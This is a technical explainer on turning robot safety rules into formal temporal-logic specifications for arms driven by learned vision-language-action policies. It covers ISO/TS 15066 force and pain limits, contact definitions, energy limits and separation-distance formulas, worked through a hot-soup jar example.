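# Formal safety specifications for robot manipulation and the gap that blocks certification

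## What a safety rule must contain before a machine can check it

A formal safety specification for a robot is a safety rule written so that a computer program can decide, from a record of what the robot did, whether the robot obeyed it. Engineers have long written such specifications for circuits, software and conventional robot controllers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to apply the method to robots whose behaviour comes from a neural network. These robots are more flexible than conventional ones, and developers want them to work near people and breakable things. To certify a robot for that work, a rule such as "close the jar before you lift it" has to be turned into a measured quantity, then a logical formula, then a check on sensor readings, then evidence about the network. Each conversion can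 lose part of what the rule meant.

### Manipulation, programmed and learned

The roboticist Matthew Mason defined manipulation as "an agent's control of its environment through selective contact", a definition MIT (2025) presents in the opening lecture of its manipulation course. Contact also makes manipulation hard to keep safe. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that the equations of motion switch abruptly when a gripper passes from free movement to impact, sticking or sliding. A command to reach a point just inside a stiff surface produces a large force, so limiting positions does not limit forces. The boundary of the robot is also open to dispute, and Mason (2018) asked in *Toward Robotic Manipulation* whether a tool belongs to the agent or to the things it manipulates. If a jar in the gripper counts as part of the robot, the measured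 distance between the robot and a bystander can shrink by the jar's width.

Industrial arms traditionally repeat a motion that a person has set. According to OSHA (1987), the US workplace safety agency, a trained operator usually keyed in the task on a handheld teach pendant, in steps such as up-down and left-right, and the robot repeated it. The agency's later definition of an industrial robot, quoted in AIHA's *Updated Information on Robot System Safety Published in OSHA Manual* (2021), still includes "variable programmed motions". When the motion is programmed, an engineer knows before the shift starts where the arm will be at each moment, and can measure clearances and speeds along that path.

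A learned policy offers no such path. It is a neural network trained on data to turn camera images, joint readings and an instruction into robot motions. The large versions are called vision-language-action models (VLAs). *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two joined parts: a vision-language model that encodes the images and the instruction, and an "action expert" that turns the result into movements. In many VLAs, the action expert starts from random noise and refines it over several passes, so the same images and instruction can lead to different motions.

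Each time the network runs, it outputs a chunk of future actions. The robot executes the first few and then switches to a newer chunk. Executing fewer actions per chunk lets the robot react sooner, but *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) notes that it also requires more computation and creates more joins between separately generated pieces of motion. In *ManiGuard*, a benchmark for safe manipulation, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a Franka arm at 20 actions per second and executed eight actions from each chunk, or 0.4 seconds of motion.

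All of that motion is based on a single observation, and *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) points out that the scene may have changed by the time the arm acts. If the arm waits 100 milliseconds for the network to compute, then by the formula of Wen and colleagues, an action starts on average 275 milliseconds after the image it is based on, and the last of the eight starts after 450 milliseconds. A hand moving at one metre per second covers 45 centimetres in 450 milliseconds. In their simulations, with objects moving at only 0.1 metres per second, a 100-millisecond delay cut task success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. These figures measure task success, not injuries, but the delay is the same when the moving object is a person's hand.

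A VLA has no explicit model of the world. An engineer cannot look inside the network and find a statement of the jar's mass or a rule that soup can spill from an open jar. Rerunning the policy doesn't reliably produce the same path either. Peng and colleagues started two simulated runs from identical states with identical random seeds, but the graphics software rendered the first camera image slightly differently, changing 39% of the pixels in one view. The physics of contact amplified this difference until the runs had different lengths.

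### A jar of soup, a person and a laptop

Consider a Franka arm, a robot arm with seven joints, under the control of a VLA. An open jar of hot soup stands on a table. A person is working at the same table, and a laptop stands between the jar and its destination. The instruction is to close the jar and carry it across. Four requirements apply, a requirement being a safety rule as people write it in a standard, a law or an instruction:

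- The contact rule: if the arm touches the person's hand, the force must stay below a limit.
- The distance rule: while the arm moves, it must keep a safe distance from the person.
- The keep-out rule: the arm must never carry the jar over the laptop.
- The lid rule: the arm must never lift the jar before it is closed.

The contact rule belongs to power and force limiting (PFL), an established mode of shared work that allows contact within limits. The distance rule belongs to another established mode, speed and separation monitoring (SSM), which slows or stops the robot before it can reach a person. The keep-out rule depends on recognising a particular object, and the lid rule depends on the order of events.

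A task-completion score covers none of the four. Peng and colleagues tested a rule much like the lid rule in 26 simulated tasks, in which a Franka arm had to close a hinged jar and then carry it to a marked spot. After fine-tuning on safe demonstrations, the VLA π0.5 completed 25 of 78 runs under standard conditions. It broke a safety clause in four of those 25 runs and in 26 of the 53 it did not complete.

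### What the lid rule leaves out

A specification is a requirement rewritten so that a program can decide whether a given run satisfies it. The program works on a trace, the time-stamped record of one full execution of the policy (a rollout). To check the lid rule, the program needs a trace that includes the angle of the lid's hinge and some sign of whether the table still supports the jar. If the trace lacks the hinge angle, the program can't check the rule, however well it is worded.

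The variables are used to define predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about one moment of a trace, such as "the jar is closed" or "the jar is on the table". Most predicates depend on a threshold that their wording doesn't state. Peng and colleagues also require the jar to stay upright, and they limit tilt to 30 degrees for jars and 15 degrees for containers that carry liquid. Their example jar holds a can of beans, so the soup would presumably need the stricter limit. Someone had to choose both numbers, because the word "upright" doesn't specify them. Defining "lift" as "no longer on the table" also changes its meaning. An arm can drag the open jar across the table and spill soup without breaking the rule, because the jar never leaves the table.

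The rule also needs a time structure, which the English sentence expresses with the word "before". Peng and colleagues word their version as "The jar must stay on the table until its hinge is closed". The last requirement is a decision procedure, and a three-state automaton is enough for this rule. It starts in a waiting state and reads the two predicates at every step. If the jar is closed, the automaton moves permanently to a satisfied state. If the jar is open and on the table, the automaton stays in the waiting state. If the jar is open and off the table, the automaton moves permanently to a violated state.

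Once the automaton has reached the satisfied state, the run counts as safe even if the lid springs open again in mid-air. Requiring that the jar never be off the table while open takes a different formula: at every moment, the jar is on the table or it is closed. The two formulas agree on every run in which the lid, once closed, stays closed. They differ when the lid reopens off the table, which could scald someone, and the English sentence could mean either formula.

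### The temporal operators

Two languages supply most of the vocabulary. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) describes the order and persistence of events in a finite record. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, contains reusable rule templates for kitchen robots written in LTLf. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued signals. Each predicate compares a quantity with a threshold, and each temporal operator can carry a time window in seconds. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any predicates or formulas.

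| Operator | Holds at a given moment if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true now and at every later moment of the trace | Always: the jar is not above the laptop. |
| eventually φ | φ is true now or at some later moment | Eventually: the jar stands at its destination. |
| φ until ψ | ψ becomes true at some moment, and φ is true at every moment before that | The jar is on the table until it is closed; a robot that never closes it breaks the rule. |
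| φ weak until ψ | as for "until", except that ψ may never come, in which case φ must stay true to the end | The same rule, but a robot that leaves the open jar standing keeps it. |
| always (if φ, then eventually ψ within 0.5 seconds) | every time φ is true, ψ is true at some moment in the following half second | Whenever the hand is too close, the arm stops within 0.5 seconds. |

The last row is what people usually mean by "always within 0.5 seconds". STL can also attach the time window to "always" itself, which instead requires φ to hold throughout the next half second, as in a rule that the arm must stand still for that long after a touch.

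The difference between "until" and "weak until" matters when a robot does nothing. Under ordinary "until", an idle arm beside an open jar counts as unsafe, so Peng and colleagues chose the weak form. Yet the text version of their specifications writes the weak operator as U, the usual symbol for ordinary "until". They report that their checking program is identical under either reading. This is because of the kind of violation such a program can detect.

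### Safety properties

In computer science, a safety property is a rule that some "bad thing" never happens. Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) defines this precisely. A property P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that violates P however the execution continues. For the lid rule with "weak until", the bad prefix ends when the open jar leaves the table, and nothing the arm does afterwards can undo the violation. A monitor can therefore detect every violation of a safety property after finitely many observations (*Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, 2010).

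A liveness property, the counterpart of a safety property, is a rule that some "good thing" eventually happens. No beginning of a run rules it out, because a jar that has not reached its destination may still get there. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" is one of their examples. For the jar, the safety part is that it does not leave the table before it is closed, and the liveness part is that somebody eventually closes it. "Weak until" keeps only the safety part. The two operators therefore have the same bad prefixes, and a program that raises an alarm only at a bad prefix raises the same alarms for both.

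The technical term "safety" does not match the everyday word. One of the templates of Huang and colleagues requires that every object the robot releases eventually settles, without rolling or spilling. This rule concerns harm, but it has the form of a liveness property, and in a finite trace its violation is certain only when the record ends. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, provided that time keeps advancing. If the arm must stop within half a second, a checker can detect a violation once that time has passed. For a robot near people, a rule with a deadline is usually also more useful, since "the arm eventually stops" sets no limit on how long the arm may keep moving.

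However, a fault that appears in the trace may still be hidden from the observer. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) covers the case where the observer can access only some of the predicates. A run with a fault and a run without one can then produce the same observations, in which case the only justified verdict is "unknown". With a jar, this can happen as soon as the gripper's fingers cover the hinge.

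### Specifying, monitoring, verifying and certifying

To specify is to fix the variables, thresholds and formula. A finished specification contains no information yet about any particular robot.

A monitor applies the specification to one run, reading the trace step by step and reporting the first violation. It needs no model of the policy, so it can check what Bollig calls a black-box system, one that can be studied only through its executions. The monitor of Peng and colleagues never intervenes, and the run continues after a violation. Safety filters, which are separate controllers, change or stop the motion.

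Verifying a system means showing that all its possible runs satisfy the specification. Model checking, the classical technique, explores every possible execution of a model of the system and either confirms that all of them satisfy the specification or returns one that does not. For the soup example, the model would have to include the network, the arm, the contact between fingers and glass, the cameras and the person. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for a violating run and offers no guarantee if it finds none. Monitoring many runs does not verify the system either. Even if an arm completed 78 independent runs without a violation, a true violation rate of almost 4% would still be compatible with that record at 95% confidence.

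Certification is a judgement that a responsible body or the manufacturer makes about a whole machine in a stated use, based on documented evidence. A proof can be part of that evidence, but it cannot show that 15 degrees was the right tilt, that the list of rules was complete, or that the sensor reporting "closed" works when steam covers the lens.

Peng and colleagues ran into one of these breaks when they moved from simulation to a physical Franka arm. The formulas still applied, but the monitor could not evaluate them because their predicates read the simulator's internal state. A human operator judged safety instead. Anyone who wants to certify an arm like the one with the soup needs to know at which step from sentence to certificate precision is lost, and why. The four rules may lose it at different steps.

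## Force limits: from a pain threshold to a speed the robot may not exceed

The contact rule limits the force on the person's hand, and the published limit for sustained contact is 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object. This figure applies to power and force limiting and comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. The current edition of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), incorporates most of that specification and lists the contact limits in Annex M as guidance. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), the limits and methods passed into the annex unchanged, so experiments on the older specification still apply.

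### Pain tests on 100 adults

The limits are based mainly on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 body sites on 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each person began to feel pain. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes the test surface as a flat piece of metal with rounded edges and an area of 1.4 square centimetres.

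Pain is a cautious substitute for injury. Zanella and colleagues note that it begins at lower loads than mild injury does, and that reliable data on mild injury in living people hardly exist. Critics object that a risk assessment has to rate the severity of possible harm, which a pain threshold does not measure. The limits also depend on who was tested. ISO's standard covers workplaces where the public has no free access and the operators are working adults. If the person at the soup table is a child, no test supports the 140 newtons.

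The Mainz tests measured slow, steady pressure, whereas a collision begins with a short impact. Tissue tolerates more force when the load is brief, so the specification doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face. The limit for brief contact with a hand is therefore 280 newtons. The doubling is based on older biomechanical evidence, not the Mainz measurements. Zanella and colleagues cite newer studies that measure pain in actual impacts, and the specification describes its values as open to revision.

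### The contact rule as a formula

Let F be the force on the hand in newtons. One way to write the contact rule in STL is:

always (F ≤ 280) and always (eventually within 0.5 seconds, F ≤ 140)

The first part caps the force at every moment. The second part prohibits the force from staying above 140 newtons for longer than half a second. A short program can check both parts on a recorded force signal.

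The program can also calculate robustness, the amount by which a trace satisfies or violates an STL formula. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin for a contact force F as 1 − F/F_max, where F_max is the limit. With a limit of 280 newtons, a peak of 210 newtons gives a margin of 0.25 and a peak of 350 newtons gives −0.25. The robustness of an "always" formula is the lowest margin in the trace.

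Even this simple rule has a second plausible formula. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, apply the limit of 280 newtons during the first half second of an impact and 140 newtons from then on. In STL, that is:

always (F ≤ 280) and always (if contact lasts throughout the next 0.5 seconds, then F ≤ 140 at the end of them)

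The two formulas differ when the force swings above and below 140 newtons after the first half second, which only the first formula permits. This happens in practice. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions and found a type in which the force kept oscillating after the initial impact.

Both formulas are easy to write and check, but a monitor that reads F raises an alarm only after the force has passed the limit, when the hand already hurts. To prevent the violation, the specification limits the robot's speed before contact.

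### From a force to a speed

The conversion relies on a model with two masses and a spring. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the hand is a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation:

1. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Total momentum stays constant, so that common speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
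2. Before contact, the kinetic energy is ½ m_R v². At the moment of greatest compression it is ½ m_R² v² / (m_R + m_H). The difference is ½ μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is the reduced mass of the pair.
3. The spring now holds this energy. A spring that pushes with force F stores F²/2k.
4. Setting ½ μv² equal to F²/2k and solving for v gives v = F/√(μk).

Substituting the force limit for F gives the highest speed at which the robot may make contact. The force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, so whether the two bodies then bounce apart or stay together does not affect the peak. The specification derives the same formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, with no rebound, but Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary.

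*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the human body, including a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand. For the robot, the specification uses half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole payload, which comes to 5.54 kilograms for a Franka arm with no gripper or load. The reduced mass of the hand and arm is then 0.54 kilograms. The calculated speed limit for hitting a hand that is free to recoil is 280/√(0.54 × 75,000), or about 1.39 metres per second.

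A hand clamped against the table cannot recoil, so in the model its mass is infinite and μ equals m_R. The calculated speed falls to 0.43 metres per second under the brief limit and to 0.22 metres per second under the sustained limit.

The drop is large because a clamped hand cannot move away with the arm. At 1.39 metres per second the arm carries about 5.3 joules, but only 0.52 joules go into compressing the tissue of a free hand before hand and arm move off together. When the hand is clamped, all of the arm's energy goes into the tissue, so the arm may carry only 0.52 joules at contact.

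In the model, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after first touch if the hand is free and about 14 milliseconds after if it is clamped. A VLA that issues 20 actions per second, as in the tests of Peng and colleagues, produces one every 50 milliseconds, so the force peaks before the policy can respond to the contact. The policy can therefore affect the peak force only through the arm's speed at contact.

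The model contains no motors, so it doesn't cover what happens after the peak. An arm that arrives at 0.22 metres per second can still keep pressing a clamped hand against the table with more than 140 newtons. Preventing this requires a separate force setting in the robot's controller, and factory settings vary. Svarny and colleagues report that the second strictest preset on the UR10e, a larger collaborative arm, allows 120 newtons at the tool, while the least strict allows 250.

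### Brief contact with a clamped hand

The limit for a clamped hand is 280 or 140 newtons, depending on whether the contact counts as "transient" or "quasi-static". In their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the specification of that name defines each term twice. In the first pair of definitions, contact is quasi-static if the body part cannot move away and transient if it can recoil. The second pair adds that quasi-static contact lasts for an extended time and transient contact is short.

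Suppose the arm traps the person's hand against the table, detects the collision and withdraws after a tenth of a second. The hand could not recoil, so the contact was not transient. It was also too short to be quasi-static under the second definition. This case is common because almost all collaborative robots now stop or withdraw when they detect a collision.

Kirschner and colleagues describe four readings that an engineer could defend:

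- Reading A: the contact is short and therefore transient. The engineer applies the 280-newton limit and puts the hand's ordinary mass of 0.6 kilograms into the formula, as if the hand could recoil.
- Reading B: the contact is transient, but the engineer gives the hand infinite mass because it is clamped. Version B1 uses the specification's value for the robot's mass, and version B2 calculates the mass from the arm's posture.
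- Reading C: the hand is clamped, so the contact is quasi-static. The specification has no speed formula for this case, and the engineer must measure the force and compare it with 140 newtons.
- Reading D: the engineer measures the force, as in reading C, but compares it with 280 newtons because the contact is short.

For contact between a Franka arm and a human hand, the speeds permitted under readings A and B1 differ by a factor of three. Other users of the specification interpret it in still other ways. A white paper from the certification group TÜV Austria treats a contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can withdraw afterwards. Svarny and colleagues count a constrained impact as transient if no clamping follows.

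Kirschner and colleagues tested the calculated speeds on four commercial arms. Each arm struck a fixed measuring device, with a spring in place of the hand's tissue, at a central point and an outer point of its workspace. They did not run reading A, for which they had slightly lower speeds than the calculation above (1.29 metres per second for the Franka arm), because they expected forces beyond the device's maximum of 500 newtons. For reading B1, they measured these peak forces:

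| Arm | Speed | Central point | Outer point |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

Five of the eight forces exceed 280 newtons, though none would if the formula were reliable. (The paper's text gives an excess of more than 100 newtons for the UR10e at the central point, but its table gives 316 newtons, an excess of 36.) At the same speed, position alone changed the force by 61 newtons for the Franka arm and by 135 for the Techman arm. A formula with one fixed mass per robot cannot reproduce such differences. Kirschner and colleagues also name factors that the model omits, such as how sensitively the robot detects a collision and how far it travels while braking.

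For reading B2, Kirschner and colleagues calculated a better estimate of the Franka arm's effective mass, 2.9 kilograms. This lower mass permitted a higher speed, 0.55 metres per second, and the measured forces rose to 413 and 347 newtons. They concluded that nobody should use the formula to estimate impact forces on a clamped hand.

Their results for a person's back are harder to use. They report that the formula mostly overestimates the force there, but for readings B1 and B2 their table lists the same test speeds for the back as for the hand. The back is softer and has a higher force limit, so the formula would allow the Franka arm to move at about 0.95 metres per second against a clamped back, more than twice the speed tested. Svarny and colleagues provide better evidence that the formula can be too strict. They found that in some set-ups an arm could move at up to four times the prescribed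 speed and stay within the force limits. The formula can therefore be too strict or too lenient, depending on the robot, its settings and the place of contact.

The remaining option is measurement, which readings C and D require anyway. Kirschner and colleagues needed about half an hour to set up each contact point and about six trials to find a safe speed, or 0.87 hours for one point and one body part. Three contact points and two body parts would take 5.22 hours, not counting pressure measurements or changes to the robot's path. They consider this uneconomic for workplaces that change often, because every change requires a new validation. Their estimate also assumes that someone can identify the three contact points, which is hard for a VLA because it follows no fixed path.

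The 2025 revision may not have settled the definitions. Kirschner and colleagues judged a 2020 draft still unclear. The final text includes a clause of contact-related definitions, but published paraphrases of the standard differ. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, distinguishes quasi-static from transient contact only by whether the person can evade, which would make the brief clamping of a hand quasi-static. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2026) describes quasi-static contact as clamping or crushing "for a prolonged period of time", and under that wording brief clamping would again be neither quasi-static nor transient. Ferraro and colleagues found a related gap in ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for robots, which does not clearly define "clamping force".

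The specification's writer must therefore choose a reading and state it. The strictest choice adds a clause to the formula: always (if the hand is clamped, F ≤ 140). For the speed limit, Zanella and colleagues recommend combining the infinite hand mass with the sustained force limit wherever clamping is possible. Any downward motion can clamp a hand resting on a table, so the soup arm would be limited to the calculated 0.22 metres per second. That speed still needs to be confirmed by measurement, because the measured forces differed so much from the calculated ones.

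### Contact area, mass and body part

The specification limits both force and pressure, and pressure depends on the contact area. Zanella and colleagues state that the force limits assume an area of at most one square centimetre, and that doubling the area doubles the permitted speed. This can only hold where pressure is the stricter limit, since a larger area does not raise the limit on total force. The reference area is also uncertain. The Mainz researchers used 1.4 square centimetres, and Ferraro and colleagues found both 0.5 and 1 square centimetre in different parts of the new ISO 10218-1. At a given pressure, the force over 1.4 square centimetres is 40% higher than over 1 square centimetre.

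In the soup example, the jar may be the first thing to touch the person, and the contact area then depends on whether its side or its rim hits them. The limits don't help when the gripper holds a knife, because the specification covers only blunt contact and advises avoiding contact with sharp parts altogether. Pagliarani and colleagues add that clamping, tools and heat each need criteria beyond a limit on impact force. A jar of hot soup, for example, can burn a hand while pressing on it with five newtons. The new edition of ISO 10218-2 makes a similar point by contrasting a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues.

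The mass of the hand is also a modelling choice. A value of 0.6 kilograms implies that the hand recoils almost independently of the arm. Rustler and colleagues used 5.6 kilograms, the mass of a whole arm, in experiments with the hand's force limits. With that value, the calculated speed limit for the Franka robot falls from 1.39 to 0.61 metres per second, although the hand can still recoil. The right mass depends on how the person is holding their arm on impact.

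On the robot's side, the quantity that matters is the effective mass, the mass that the arm presents at the contact point in the direction of impact. It changes with posture. For a unit vector u in the direction of impact, the formula is:

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

M is the inertia matrix, which describes how the arm's mass resists acceleration of the joints. J is the Jacobian, which converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both depend on the joint angles, and even in a single posture an arm can be light in one direction and heavy in another. The specification's fixed value is usually higher than m_u, which makes it cautious, but in some postures it is lower and the calculated speed limit is too high. A payload adds its full mass, so a one-kilogram jar lowers the Franka arm's clamped limit from 0.43 to 0.40 metres per second, before counting the gripper.

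Engineers can use this dependence to gain speed. An arm with seven joints can often reach the same point in several postures, and a controller can choose one with a low effective mass. Rustler and colleagues used the effective mass to estimate the force of each collision and stopped the robot only if the estimate exceeded the limit. In a mock pick-and-place task, productivity rose by more than 45% compared with stopping at every touch. But they told the program in advance which obstacles could give way. A robot beside a person would have to work this out from its sensors, and do so again whenever the person puts a hand down on the table.

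The body part affects the speed limit most. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list the force limits, stiffnesses and masses below. The speeds are calculated for a Franka arm of 5.54 kilograms, using the brief force limit for someone who can recoil and the sustained limit for someone who is clamped. The two force limits are the same for the face.

| Body region | Sustained limit | Stiffness | Mass | Speed if free | Speed if clamped |
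|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.32 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.80 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 1.00 m/s | 0.47 m/s |

The hand has the highest speed limit when it is free and the second lowest when it is clamped. A free hand is so light that its recoil absorbs most of the impact, but a hand clamped against a table cannot recoil. A heavy body part such as the chest hardly recoils even when it is free, so most of the difference between its two speed limits comes from the force limit, which is twice as high for a free body part.

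If a controller cannot detect which body part the robot might hit, its speed limit has to be set for the face. For the soup arm, that limit is 0.10 metres per second if clamping is possible, less than a tenth of the speed permitted for a free hand. Zanella and colleagues report that most industrial installations use such worst-case limits, partly because tracking people reliably is difficult and partly because smaller companies prefer simple systems.

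The revised ISO 10218-1 also offers the option of limiting what the robot is capable of. Its new Class I covers robots that cannot exceed a speed of 250 millimetres per second or a force of 50 newtons, and whose moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms. Ferraro and colleagues note that 50 newtons is below the onset of pain at every site in the Mainz study. A Franka arm does not qualify, because its moving parts weigh about 11 kilograms.

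Padding the robot can also raise the speed limit. Svarny and colleagues extended the speed formula to include a soft cover that absorbs part of the energy. With their values for one commercial skin, the cover absorbs about 0.38 joules, nearly three times what a clamped hand may absorb under the sustained limit. This doubles the calculated speed for a clamped hand and a UR10e, from 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second. However, the cover protects only where it makes contact, and objects the robot carries, such as a soup jar, are not padded.

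### Limiting energy instead of force

Because of these difficulties, some researchers control energy instead of force. Kirschner and colleagues argue that force and pressure depend on both the robot and the person, so they are hard to predict and control. Energy is easier because the arm already has it before contact. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) converts each force limit into an energy limit with the spring formula F²/2k. For a hand, this gives 0.52 joules for brief contact and 0.13 joules for sustained contact.

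The control software enforces the limit with an energy tank, a number that represents the arm's energy budget. The software subtracts the work the motors do to speed the arm up and adds back the energy they remove when braking. If the tank is nearly empty, the software scales down the motor commands. In free motion, the sum of the arm's kinetic energy and the energy in the tank is constant, so the arm's kinetic energy can never exceed the starting budget.

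This approach improves on the speed formula because the controller does not need the arm's inertia matrix, which manufacturers often do not publish. A single limit on total kinetic energy also covers every direction and every point of contact, because an arm that moves a contact point at speed v in direction u has a total kinetic energy of at least ½ m_u v².

However, an energy limit is no simpler to set for the person than a speed limit. The 0.13 joules come from the same 140 newtons and tissue stiffness, and they also change with the body part and contact area. The choice between 0.13 and 0.52 joules also depends on the disputed meaning of "quasi-static". Zanella and colleagues add that limiting the arm's whole kinetic energy to what the tissue can absorb assumes that the person is always clamped. A free hand would permit about 5.3 joules, ten times the 0.52-joule limit. Benzi and colleagues'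 method therefore introduces a conservative assumption here, although they present it as a way to avoid such assumptions.

A limit on kinetic energy also does not prevent slow squeezing, because an arm that presses a hand against the table while barely moving has almost no kinetic energy, however hard it presses. In the design of Benzi and colleagues, energy that the arm loses in a contact flows back into the tank so that a collision does not slow the rest of the task. The tank therefore sets no fixed limit on the energy that can pass into the hand over a long contact. Other researchers also limit the power of the motors or the energy stored in the controller's virtual springs. Benzi and colleagues tested their controller only in simulation.

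A more radical proposal is to drop the pain tests and measure how much energy causes injury. Such thresholds exist, mostly from car-safety research on skulls and necks, and they vary less between people than pain does. But they are for fractures and other serious damage, and are of little use for predicting bruises or cuts. The same energy can also have very different effects depending on the object. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle, which causes sharp pain, with a foam ball, which may cause none.

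Energy limits are a good way to control a robot arm, and safety filters can enforce them during motion, including lower limits for sharp tools. It is still necessary to know which part of a person's body the arm may touch, over what area, and whether the person can move away.

### Forces on objects

The soup arm also has to press on the lid, but nobody has published force limits for jars, hinges and laptop screens comparable to those for the human body. Zhang and colleagues say such limits should take the form of a force envelope, which restricts the size of the force, how quickly it changes, and its impulse, which is the force added up over time. Each limit can apply to a particular region or phase of the task. Zhang and colleagues also list standardised force measures among the things the field still lacks.

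STL can easily express an envelope. A rule for the lid might require that, whenever the arm is closing the lid, the force is at most F_max and changes by at most R newtons per second. A program can calculate the impulse from the force signal and treat it as another signal with its own limit. Setting the limits is again the difficult part. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to exceed 5 newtons on a cable, where a person supplies the value. For the jar, someone would have to test the glass and the hinge or get figures from the manufacturer, and a VLA that handles many kinds of jar would need values for each kind.

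Force limits for objects also differ from those for people because the task requires a certain force. A jar lid that latches at 30 newtons will not close at 20, so the envelope needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. If the lid's old hinge breaks at 25 newtons, no force satisfies both limits, and the robot should not try to close it.

The same force reading can fall under the limits for people or the limits for objects. Suppose the arm measures 100 newtons while it closes the lid. The lid may be stiff, or a finger may be caught under the rim. For a finger, 100 newtons is within the force limit of 140, but the pressure may be far too high because the rim is narrow. For the lid, 100 newtons may be harmless or may crack the glass. A monitor cannot select the correct limit from the force signal alone, because the signal does not identify what the arm is touching.

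## Distance rules: how far a moving arm must stay from a person

The distance rule keeps a moving arm from touching people at all, so the robot doesn't have to distinguish a stiff lid from a trapped finger. Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the robot must slow down or stop while it still has room to do so. The gap this requires is called the protective separation distance, S.

The formula for S, like the force limits, comes from ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new standards in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They found that the formula is now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2, which is binding, unlike the annex with the force limits. They expect SSM to remain the better choice for many tasks that need higher speeds.

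### The formula and a worked example

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second while the soup arm moves towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 seconds.

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres.
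- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking. Its average speed is half its initial speed, so this is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres.
- C is the intrusion allowance, the distance a body part can move into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
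- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

The first three terms add up to 0.89 metres. The other three depend mostly on the sensors. For a small shared workspace, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) puts them at 0.12 metres in total, while an example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) allows 0.33 metres. The soup arm would therefore need a gap of 1.01 to 1.22 metres.

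The required gap is longer than the reach of a Franka arm, which is about 0.86 metres from its base. Most people working at the same table would be within the required gap, so the arm could not move at 1.0 metre per second while they were there.

Slowing the arm shortens the gap, but the person's own movement accounts for most of it. Even a robot that barely moves needs 0.16 metres plus the last three terms, because the person keeps approaching during the reaction time. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) solves the formula for the highest speed the robot may have at a given gap d:

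v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − C_total)) − aT_r − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, a is the robot's deceleration, T_r is the reaction time and C_total is the sum of the last three terms. With the example's braking and reaction times and 0.33 metres for C_total, the soup arm may move at these speeds:

| Gap | Person at 0.8 m/s | Person at 1.6 m/s | Person at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
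| 0.5 m | 0.24 m/s | 0.02 m/s | must stop |
| 0.6 m | 0.46 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.84 m/s | 0.48 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.15 m/s | 0.74 m/s | 0.60 m/s |

With a hand half a metre from the jar and an assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second, the arm practically stands still.

### The distance rule as a formula

Let d be the shortest distance between any part of the robot, including the jar, and any part of the person. The rule in STL is:

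always (the arm is stopped or d ≥ S(t))

S varies with time because it depends on the arm's current speed. "Stopped" needs a threshold, since a measured speed is rarely exactly zero.

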